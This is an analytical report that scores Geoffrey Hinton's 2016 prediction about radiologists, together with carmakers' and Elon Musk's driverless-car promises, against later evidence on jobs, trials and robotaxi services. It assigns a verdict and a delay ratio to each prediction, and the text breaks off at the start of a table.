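# Missed predictions about replacing radiologists and deploying driverless cars

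## What was predicted and what counts as coming true

During the 2010s, prominent AI researchers and company executives predicted that software would soon take over interpreting medical images and driving cars. Most of the dates they gave have passed, and people still do most of the work in both jobs.

The best-known prediction about medical images came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In 2016 he divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google. On 27 October that year he spoke on a panel at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a conference at Toronto's Rotman School of Management. The organiser, Creative Destruction Lab, gives that date, and the moderator, the investor Steve Jurvetson, wrote about the session the same day in *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning* (2016). The University of Toronto's *2016 marks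 important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016) put the attendance at about 600. Hinton compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down". "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, would "do better than radiologists", but added, "It might be 10 years". His five years therefore ended on 27 October 2021 and his ten years on 27 October 2026. Over that decade the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

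The predictions about cars came from many people over a longer period. Between 2012 and 2020, carmakers and technology companies, including Elon Musk's Tesla, repeatedly promised driverless cars within a few years. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also expected driverless cars but gave no date. In a version of *Automated Vehicles for Safety* archived in December 2018, it wrote that fully autonomous cars and trucks "will become a reality". NHTSA is now more guarded, writing that even the most automated car a consumer can buy needs the driver's "full engagement and undivided attention". Waymo, Google's sister company, does run cars with no human driver, but only within set areas. Whether these cars fulfil the earlier promises depends on exactly what the companies promised.

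### Capability, deployment and replacement

A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images such as X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. Doctors call the interpretation a reading, and it ends in a report that the radiologist signs. Hinton's remark did not concern radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and take the images. A reading can depend on the patient as well as the image. The physician Robert Wachter recalls in *Premature Autopsy* that in the early 1980s his chest radiologist would call a faint smudge on an X-ray normal in one patient and an AIDS-related pneumonia in another. Radiologists also compare new scans with old ones and advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures.

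Predictions about automating work like this come in three kinds, each with a deadline. A capability claim is that a machine will be able to do a task at a stated standard. A deployment claim is that the machine will be in ordinary use at a stated scale. A replacement claim is that nobody will need the people who do the work now.

A fair test against doctors can settle a capability claim, but a deployment claim requires counting hospitals or scans, and a replacement claim requires counting jobs. Machines can come into general use without eliminating an occupation. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to eliminate accountants, who instead moved into advisory work. In radiology, the most demanding deployment claim concerns autonomous reading, in which software reports on images that no doctor looks at. In driving, a car that finishes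 a demonstration trip by itself is evidence of capability, while a driverless taxi service open to anyone in a city is evidence of deployment. Such a service can run for years alongside ordinary taxis.

In Toronto, Hinton made a prediction about capability and gave a piece of advice. He predicted that software would "do better than radiologists" because, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* summarises it, the software would have broader experience than any human. The prediction did not cover whether hospitals would buy the software or dismiss anyone. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, similarly separates Hinton's prediction about the diagnostic task, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside it.

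The advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if software would also replace them. Hospitals would have to adopt the software, regulators would have to allow it, and reading images would have to make up so much of the job that better software left no need for new doctors. The length of medical training shows how much Hinton was taking for granted. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 described the American path after college as four years of medical school, a preliminary year of general medicine, four years of residency, and a fellowship of one or two years. A student who entered medical school in autumn 2016 would have finished residency in 2025, after Hinton's first date and about a year before his second. Turning that student away was good advice only if hospitals in 2025 could do without one more radiologist. Hinton did address the wait by adding that "we've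 got plenty of radiologists already", but that claim is about the supply of doctors and the demand for scans and has little to do with neural networks.

People have since retold the remark as each of the other two kinds of claim. Synced's *Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference* (2017), an attendee's account, says Hinton told students that the jobs would be gone within five years, which is a replacement claim. In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", which is a deployment claim. The same facts could make one version true and another false. This report therefore scores the words Hinton spoke in 2016, and separately scores the replacement claim behind his advice.

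Hinton's remark counts as a prediction, whatever its tone, because he gave the same dates in a lecture hall, at a hospital and to a journalist. In *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017), he repeats the coyote comparison and the estimate of five years, possibly ten, and adds that he had said it at a hospital, where "It did not go down too well." Accounts of the original session differ on how serious he was. Synced called the remark a joke that Hinton often made, and later in the session Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, joked that "Serious scientists don't give timeline". But Gans remembers extraordinary confidence and no pushback from the other panellists, and The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Richard Sutton nods along in the video.

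### What "driverless" means

For cars, most of the ambiguity is in the word "driverless". Engineers classify driving systems using J3016, a standard that the professional association SAE International first published in 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes them in plain language.

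At Level 0 the car gives warnings or brakes in an emergency. At Level 1 it can steer or control its speed, and at Level 2 it can do both at once. At all three levels the human is driving and must watch the road at all times. "Driver assistance" below means Level 2. At Level 3 the system does the driving, but a person must stay ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, provided the car stays within a limited service area. "Driverless" here means Level 4, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. A driverless car may still get remote assistance, which is help from people who are not in it. At Level 5, or "full autonomy", the system can drive on all roads and in all conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and Level 5 remains hard to achieve, as Božović explained in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026).

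Level 4 differs from Level 2 in who is responsible, and from Level 5 only in where and when the car can go. That second difference matters a great deal to someone who buys a car expecting it to drive anywhere. A company can therefore deliver a working driverless service and still fall well short of a promise of full autonomy.

A level in SAE International's standard describes the role that the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on but is still the driver. A video of someone riding with their hands off the wheel therefore doesn't prove that the car is driverless. The standard also lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, meaning that SAE International wants people to stop using them. Both words suited publicity because a listener could take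 them to mean anything from Level 2 upwards.

The meaning of a numbered level can depend on when the promise was made. In May 2013 NHTSA published a scale that stopped at Level 4. The US Department of Transportation defined Level 4 as a car that performs all the safety-critical driving for an entire trip, without the occupant being expected to take control. The SAE levels replaced that scale in October 2016 and, as WonderHowTo explains, split the old Level 4 into the present Levels 4 and 5. An executive who promised "Level 4" in 2015 may have meant what is now Level 4 or Level 5.

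### Scoring a prediction

A prediction needs an event, a date and a stated confidence to be fully scored, and few of the famous ones have all three.

The event is often the hardest part of a prediction to pin down. Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?* asked whether Hinton's claim required the software to be better than all radiologists, across all medical facilities. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, but that still leaves open which images and which doctors. One solution is to use a standard that the profession already has. When Hinton's five years were up, *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* used one of the three parts of the examination that British radiologists must pass before they can practise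 independently. In that part, a candidate interprets 30 X-ray images in 35 minutes and must get at least 27 right. This gives a clear pass or fail, but it tests much less than Hinton predicted, since it leaves out the rest of the exam and covers only one type of image. It is fairer to take the original words in their ordinary sense, which for Hinton means the usual range of images that radiologists read, and to record any narrower success as narrower than the prediction.

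Each prediction then gets one of five verdicts:

- Met: the event happened as described, by the date.
- Met late: the event happened as described, but after the date.
- Met in a weaker form: something narrower happened, such as a driverless service in a few cities after a promise of cars that could go anywhere.
- Not met: the date has passed, and neither the event nor a recognisable narrower version of it has happened.
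- Not yet due: the date is still to come.

A speaker who gives two dates, as Hinton did, gets a verdict on each.

The verdict "met late" covers delays of both six months and ten years, so it is also useful to calculate a delay ratio. This is the time an event took, or has taken so far, divided by the time predicted for it. Suppose a firm announced in January 2015 that it would sell a laundry-folding robot within two years, and the robot went on sale in January 2021. The delay ratio would be six years divided by two, or 3. If the robot were still not on sale in December 2026, the ratio would be almost 6, but this would be a lower bound because the ratio would keep rising until the robot went on sale.

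The delay ratio depends on which predicted date is used. If an event that Hinton expected within five years had still not happened by early December 2026, its ratio would be just over 2 using the five-year date, but just over 1 using his ten-year limit, which looks like a near miss. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton has since said that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would move the five-year date to about 2031.

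How confident a prediction was is a separate question from how late it was. Forecasters are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the predicted events happen. For example, if they give each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty occur. Overconfidence means stating predictions with more certainty than the rate at which they come true supports. Measuring calibration or overconfidence properly requires numerical probabilities, and Hinton gave none. "Completely obvious" could mean 99% or 80%, and "It might be 10 years" weakens it by an unknown amount.

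Hinton gave no probability, and his score depends on which one the grader assumes. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 99% scores 0.98, one of 80% scores 0.64 and one of 50% scores 0.25. Grading Hinton this way therefore mostly measures the grader's guess at what he meant. Even with a stated probability of 80%, a single miss would show very little about calibration, because a forecaster should expect to be wrong on one in five such predictions.

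A large set of predictions can show overconfidence even if the speakers gave no probabilities. If many speakers sounded close to certain and only a small share of the events they predicted happened on time, they were overconfident on any sensible translation of their words into probabilities. But this inference requires the predictions to be reasonably independent. Ten promises from one executive about the same car are much weaker evidence than ten promises from ten companies, and even ten companies may have copied each other's dates.

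## The radiology prediction compared with the record

Both of Hinton's deadlines, October 2021 and October 2026, have passed. Hospitals still needed radiologists on both dates, so the replacement claim behind his advice was wrong. His explicit prediction, that software would "do better than radiologists", has a much better record. By autumn 2026, software working alone had outperformed most of the radiologists it was compared with in one broad test, done about as well as them in another and done worse in a third.

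### Jobs, pay and workload

The 10% growth in active US radiologists over the decade is an estimate that Herpfer, a University of Virginia researcher who studies the labour market for doctors, gave to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some hospitals increased their radiology staff much faster. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had about 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. This is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because a famous hospital can hire from its neighbours. But Mayo also uses more than 250 AI models, concentrated in radiology and cardiology, so a failure to adopt AI doesn't explain its hiring.

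The number of radiologists responds slowly to demand, because it depends on how many doctors began training years earlier. If hospitals had stopped needing radiologists around 2021, the number could have kept rising as trainees finished, but pay would have stagnated and new radiologists would have struggled to find work.

Radiologists' pay rose instead of falling. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts the average at $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, making radiology the second-highest-paid medical specialty in the United States. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape survey that puts 2025 pay at $571,000, up 9% from the year before. The two figures probably come from consecutive annual surveys, since a 9% rise from $520,000 gives about $567,000. Part of the ten-year increase is inflation, and part probably reflects more work per doctor. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and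 early 2025, according to a *Journal of the American College of Radiology* figure cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Some of the extra scans came from an ageing population and wider health insurance, which a computer scientist in 2016 had little reason to forecast.

Vacancies also rose, and Mousa describes the 2025 vacancy rates as the highest ever. In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 active job postings for radiologists, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. A recruiter has an interest in publicising a shortage, and hospitals may advertise one job in several places, so the pay figures are better evidence. Employers would have had little reason to raise pay this much if radiologists had been easy to find.

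Hospitals also kept planning for more radiologists. US residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to Mousa. Doctors who took those places will finish residency in about 2030, so the programmes were expecting to need them well after Hinton's second date. Stempniak reports that the American College of Radiology has forecast 26% growth in the supply of radiologists over the next 30 years. That is about 0.8% a year, slightly slower than in the past decade. The forecast covers only supply, so it does not rule out a large fall in demand after 2030.

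The shortage extends beyond the United States. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes Kristina Lång of Lund University in Sweden, who argues for using AI in breast screening "especially as we face staff shortages". This is a researcher's description rather than a count of vacancies, but it suggests that Sweden still needs its radiologists.

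Some figures cited alongside Hinton's prediction concern the technologists who take the images. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones & O'Donnell, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has roughly 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. It adds that radiologists are also still in demand.

The replacement claim was therefore far from true on either date. A defender of Hinton could answer that he had reduced the job to one task, and that the fair question is how well software now performs it.

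### Breast screening

The strongest evidence on this question comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish randomised trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). MASAI tested whether software could safely take over some of that work.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the image. At least one radiologist read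 every mammogram, so the trial did not test autonomous reading.

The first of three sets of results, published in 2023, covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. In the same analysis, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In a later analysis, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with no increase in false positives.

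The 44% fall in readings implies that roughly 88% of women had one radiologist read their mammograms instead of two, with the software in effect replacing the second. This is because moving a share *f* of the mammograms from two readers to one reduces the number of readings by *f*/2.

Screening can detect more cancers without improving, because some of the extra cancers may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A harder test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group.

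ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. What the trial did establish is that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior". The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the top of the interval was just inside that limit.

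The evidence that AI improves detection is firmer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. But screening with AI caught 76 more cancers (338 against 262), while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 would presumably have surfaced later or at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Lång wants to follow the same women through further screening rounds, which should help to distinguish these possibilities.

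One radiologist with software was thus at least as safe as two radiologists for most women, and the combination found more cancers. These results come from one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one must still read each image. The trial does show that a program can do the work of a second radiologist, which Hinton's critics usually do not concede.

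*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of Transpara on their own, using past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Each version gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. However, a top score is only a warning, and a program that warns often enough will catch many cancers but also raise many false alarms.

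A measure called AUC takes account of both. It is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect program would have an AUC of 1. The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other programs had scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian data. Such similar scores may mean that software working alone can't get much better at this task, in which case further gains would have to come from better ways of combining it with radiologists.

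### CT and MRI

Mammograms are a favourable case for software because they show one organ and the radiologist has one main question to answer. An abdominal CT scan contains hundreds of image slices and many overlapping organs, and the radiologist also has to notice problems the scan was not ordered to find. Until recently, developers mostly built a separate program for each disease.

On 18 September 2026, Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University's medical school published a broader model, DAMO RADAR, in *Science*. It looks for 146 findings in 18 abdominal organs and other structures. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 CT examinations and the doctors' reports on them, according to the developers' summary, *RADAR*. The model first learned to locate each organ, then to link that part of the image to the matching passage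 of the report. Doctors therefore did not have to outline every abnormality by hand, a step that had made the older programs slow and expensive to build.

The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) reports in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that researchers had the model and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 senior and 15 junior, assess CT scans from 300 patients. The model's average performance was better than that of all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than the model.

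Of these tests, this one comes closest to what Hinton described in 2016, and its result arrived about five weeks before his second deadline. The model worked alone, on a broad set of problems, and was compared with a reasonable number of doctors. But in ordinary practice radiologists would also have known the patient's symptoms, medical history and laboratory results, so the test measured only image interpretation without that context. Separately, the model had an average AUC of 0.913 across nearly 40,000 real examinations, which shows that its performance did not depend on 300 chosen cases.

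When the same radiologists worked with the model, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their time per scan fell by 30.7%. In some tests, junior radiologists with AI had higher sensitivity than senior radiologists without it. DAMO Academy nevertheless compares the model to navigation software and leaves the final diagnosis to the doctor.

For prostate MRI, the best recent evidence suggests that AI performs about as well as radiologists. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes PI-CAI-2B, a program that an international team trained on 18,471 scans. The team then tested it on three groups of patients from outside the training data: 476 men with suspected cancer, and two groups of 1,108 and 390 men from screening studies of the general population. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89, and the researchers concluded that the program, working alone, was comparable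 to radiologists in normal care.

The results from the two screening groups make it hard to claim more than "comparable" performance. In the larger group, the program at one setting found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists did but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller group, the same setting led to over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies while finding a similar number of significant cancers. A hospital could not know which result to expect without testing the program on its own patients, as the researchers recommend.

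In brain imaging, software has begun to do more of the complete task. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million imaging studies from routine care. It interprets whole examinations, writes full reports and compares a patient's new scans with earlier ones, as radiologists do. Hollon reports that it outperformed both general-purpose and specialised medical models, but this does not establish that it outperforms radiologists. The work also appeared two weeks after Hinton's ten years had ended. Still, it suggests that earlier programs' narrow scope was a temporary limitation.

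### General-purpose models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also interpret medical images, although their makers did not build them mainly for that purpose. A single model can attempt any type of scan. The chatbots' results improved very quickly in the year before Hinton's second deadline.

In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five leading models on 50 difficult cases covering several types of imaging. Fully qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Its lead over the trainees is only about three of the 50 diagnoses and could be luck, but its lead over GPT-5 is about ten, which is less likely to be luck.

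The choice of cases strongly affects the results of these tests. A study in the journal *Radiology* compared seven models with two senior radiologists on 95 quiz questions from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The best model did about as well as the radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*. Yet these models were older than GPT-5, which did badly on RadLE. For RadLE, CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, deliberately chose hard cases and keeps them private. Conference questions may be easier, and some may have been in the models' training data.

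CRASH Lab's second version of the test, in 2026, evaluated 16 models on 200 cases. It also changed the scoring, as The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains. Each answer had a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

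The gap was much smaller on accuracy alone. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, came close to the radiologists. The models fell behind mainly because they gave wrong answers with confidence, and several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models with publicly available weights and models trained specifically for medicine did worse still because they attempted nearly every case.

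Those confident errors can reasonably count against the claim that the models "do better than radiologists". A surgeon who receives a report needs to know how much to rely on it, and a radiologist who is unsure can ask for another scan. But the weakness looks less permanent than it did in 2025, and the leading companies have already replaced some of the tested models with newer ones.

### Whether software did better than radiologists

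By 2021, Hinton's first date, software had beaten radiologists only on narrow questions. Mousa gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 program that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. This was a real success for the prediction and came within about a year of it, but it covered only one disease in one type of image. Even in 2025, according to Mousa, most radiology programs looked for a single finding or condition. Programs for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer made up about 60% of the total, but those conditions account for a minority of American imaging. Coverage in 2021 cannot have been much better, and the general-purpose models of that year were far behind the ones that failed RadLE four years later. The verdict for 2021 is "met in a weaker form", though software fell well short of what Hinton predicted.

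The verdict for 2026 is the same, but the software had come much closer. If Hinton meant that software would beat a typical radiologist on a typical abdominal CT scan, it is fair to say that his prediction came true a month before its deadline. But in their ordinary sense, his words cover the usual range of images, and no system had yet been shown to be better than radiologists across that range. Radiologists still did better than software on hard cases drawn from many types of scan, and about as well on prostate MRI. Most of the results favouring software also come from research tests, and accuracy often falls when a hospital installs a program trained elsewhere.

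Hinton now says he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, Stempniak reports. The 2026 results give that defence some support, but only on image interpretation.

### What stopping training would have done

Hinton's advice had no deadline, but the effect of following it can be estimated. If American residency programmes had accepted nobody new after October 2016 but let existing trainees finish, the first missing class would have begun its preliminary year in summer 2017 and completed residency in summer 2022. By December 2026 five classes would be missing, or four if everyone did a one-year fellowship before taking a job.

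The 1,208 places offered in 2025 were a record, so earlier classes were smaller. If each class had between 1,000 and 1,200 doctors, the United States would now have between 4,000 and 6,000 fewer radiologists without them. Adding those jobs to the 7,469 openings that RadBoard.io counted would increase the total by between half and four-fifths.

The damage would also be slow to repair. If the programmes decided today to accept a new class for summer 2027, those doctors would not finish residency until 2032. By then, ten classes would be missing, or between 10,000 and 12,000 radiologists. Hinton's claim that "we've got plenty of radiologists already" would have had to remain true while caseloads rose by a quarter.

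Hinton justified his advice with a forecast of five to ten years, and at the end of that period employers were competing for radiologists with pay of more than $500,000 a year. The advice may still have some merit as a warning to an individual student. Someone who began medical school in 2016 may hope to work until the 2050s, and may regret choosing radiology if software takes over most image interpretation in the 2030s.

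Programmes did not follow the advice, but it could still have put students off. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about this, and that fear of AI could make the shortage worse. She also described radiology as one of the most competitive specialties to enter, but a popular specialty can lose some good candidates and still fill its places. The record number of places offered in 2025 reflects demand from hospitals rather than from students. Even so, programmes would have had little reason to expand if fear of AI had left places empty, so any effect on recruitment was probably modest.

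In the table below, the delay ratios run to 5 December 2026. They are lower bounds, because neither event has yet happened in full.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: software does better than radiologists | October 2021 | Better on narrow questions, such as pneumonia on chest X-rays | Met in a weaker form | At least 2.02 |
| Capability: the same, with Hinton's longer limit | October 2026 | Better than most radiologists tested on abdominal CT, about equal on prostate MRI, worse on hard mixed cases | Met in a weaker form | At least 1.01 |
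| Replacement: hospitals need no new radiologists | October 2021 | Caseloads rising, with no sign of falling demand | Not met | At least 2.02 |
| Replacement: the same, with Hinton's longer limit | October 2026 | About 10% more US radiologists than in 2016, with higher pay and many vacancies | Not met | At least 1.01 |
| Advice: stop training radiologists | From October 2016 | Would have left the US with an estimated 4,000 to 6,000 fewer radiologists by December 2026 | Bad advice so far | None, as advice has no due date |

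## The driverless-car predictions compared with the record

The companies that promised driverless cars have a worse record than Hinton. Google, Waymo, Lyft and five carmakers made ten prominent promises between 2012 and 2018. None came true on time, and only one has come true since. At least 31 of Elon Musk's dated predictions about Teslas driving themselves have fallen due, and only one came true in full by its date. Yet by October 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel. Part of what the companies described now exists, though most of it does not come from the companies that promised it.

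The predictions below are judged using the same set of verdicts as Hinton's. A narrower version of what was predicted counts only if it existed by the promised date. When a company made a promise about its own cars, only those cars count. Driver assistance does not count as a narrower version of a driverless car.

### Google, Lyft and the carmakers

The earliest of these promises was also the most modest. In September 2012, at the signing of California's law on driverless cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people would be able to experience one. That gave him until September 2017. In April 2017 Waymo started inviting residents of Phoenix, Arizona, to ride in its cars, but with an employee at the wheel. It opened a service with no employee in the car to the Phoenix public in October 2020, eight years after Brin's prediction rather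 than five, for a delay ratio of 1.6.

In a TED talk in March 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, noted that his elder son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years. He said his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was partly a joke and partly a statement of intent, but it clearly meant that a Californian teenager would not need to drive by autumn 2019. That autumn, Waymo was only beginning to send cars with no employee inside to a few invited riders in the Phoenix suburbs.

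Nissan, Volvo and BMW promised self-driving cars for private drivers. Nissan said in 2013 that it would have several commercially viable autonomous models by 2020. Volvo said the same year that 100 self-driving cars would carry customers around Gothenburg from 2017. The project's first families received their cars in December 2017, but the cars had only driver assistance. In 2016, BMW announced with the chipmaker Intel and the camera company Mobileye that it would put fully automated driving into series production by 2021. The electric model that BMW had presented as the centrepiece of this plan went on sale in 2021, also with only driver assistance.

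Ford, General Motors (GM) and Lyft promised driverless taxis. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a high-volume Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It invested $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI to write the software. In December 2021 Argo's cars began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami with employees at the wheel. Ford and Volkswagen, the other main investor, closed Argo in October 2022.

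GM came closer to meeting its prediction. It told investors in November 2017 that its subsidiary Cruise would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Cruise missed that date, but in June 2022 it began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) credits Cruise with the first regular service in the centre of a major city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. GM suspended the service that autumn and disbanded it in December 2024.

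In a September 2016 essay, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021. Its passengers took more than 800 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Even if all of Waymo's current rides were booked through Lyft, they would make up about 3% of that total.

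Waymo also fell short of its own projection. In March 2018 it announced a deal for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for about a million trips a day by roughly 2022. In October 2026 it provided about 7% of that number of daily trips.

| Speaker and occasion | Promise | Due | What had happened | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, signing of California's law, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars | September 2017 | Public driverless service in Phoenix from October 2020 | Met late | 1.6 |
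| Nissan, press event in California, August 2013 | Several commercially viable autonomous models | End of 2020 | Driver assistance | Not met | At least 1.8 |
| Volvo, project announcement, December 2013 | 100 self-driving cars with customers in Gothenburg | End of 2017 | First families received cars with driver assistance | Not met | At least 3.2 |
| Chris Urmson, TED talk, March 2015 | His son will not need a driving licence | Autumn 2019 | A few invited riders near Phoenix | Not met | At least 2.6 |
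| BMW, announcement with Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production | End of 2021 | Driver assistance | Not met | At least 1.9 |
| Ford, press event in California, August 2016 | High-volume driverless cars in a ride-hailing service | End of 2021 | Rides with employees at the wheel; Argo AI closed in 2022 | Not met | At least 1.9 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, essay, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | September 2021 | Almost none | Not met | At least 2.0 |
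| The same essay | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Private cars still common | Not met | At least 1.1 |
| GM, investor presentation, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Smaller service from 2022; Cruise disbanded in 2024 | Not met | At least 4.3 |
| Waymo, Jaguar announcement, March 2018 | Fleet able to give about a million trips a day | End of 2022 | Over 500,000 trips a week in October 2026 | Not met | At least 1.8 |

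Ford, GM and Lyft have given up their programmes, so their ratios will keep rising without measuring how long the work takes.

Brin's promise is the only one in the table that required very little. A small service in one suburb was enough to fulfil it, whereas most of the others needed a large fleet or a car that people could buy. BMW, Ford and Lyft all chose 2021 and made their announcements within about three months of one another, so their misses may not be independent.

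### Elon Musk's predictions

Musk needs separate treatment because he has given so many dates. In October 2015, as Tesla released its driver-assistance system Autopilot, he said that "from a technology standpoint" the company would have a car capable of full autonomy in about three years, "maybe a bit sooner". Because he was predicting technical capability, slow regulation cannot excuse the delay. More than 11 years later, the Teslas that customers drive still need human supervision, so the delay ratio is at least 11.1 divided by 3, or 3.7. If a driverless car in a limited area is close enough to what he predicted, the delay ended in January 2026, when Tesla first gave rides in Austin with no employee in the car, and the ratio is 3.4.

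Musk soon shortened the estimate. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". In October 2016 Tesla said that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, and Musk said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls, even to charge it. In February 2018 he put the trip three to six months away. Tesla has never staged it. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the country without taking over from the software, but he was supervising from the driver's seat throughout.

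At an event for investors in April 2019, Musk said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road, though not everywhere, because some regulators would take longer. At the end of 2020 it had none. On 4 December 2026 it had 1,958 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, about 0.2% of a million.

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would launch unsupervised driving as a paid service in Austin in June. The service opened on time, on 22 June, but with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In April he was confident that by the end of the year people in many American cities would be able to fall asleep in their Teslas and wake up at their destinations. In July he expected robotaxis to be available to about half the US population by the same date. Neither prediction came true. In September he said there should be no safety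 driver by the end of the year, and Tesla began removing its employees from some cars about three weeks after that deadline.

| Date | Prediction | Due | Outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
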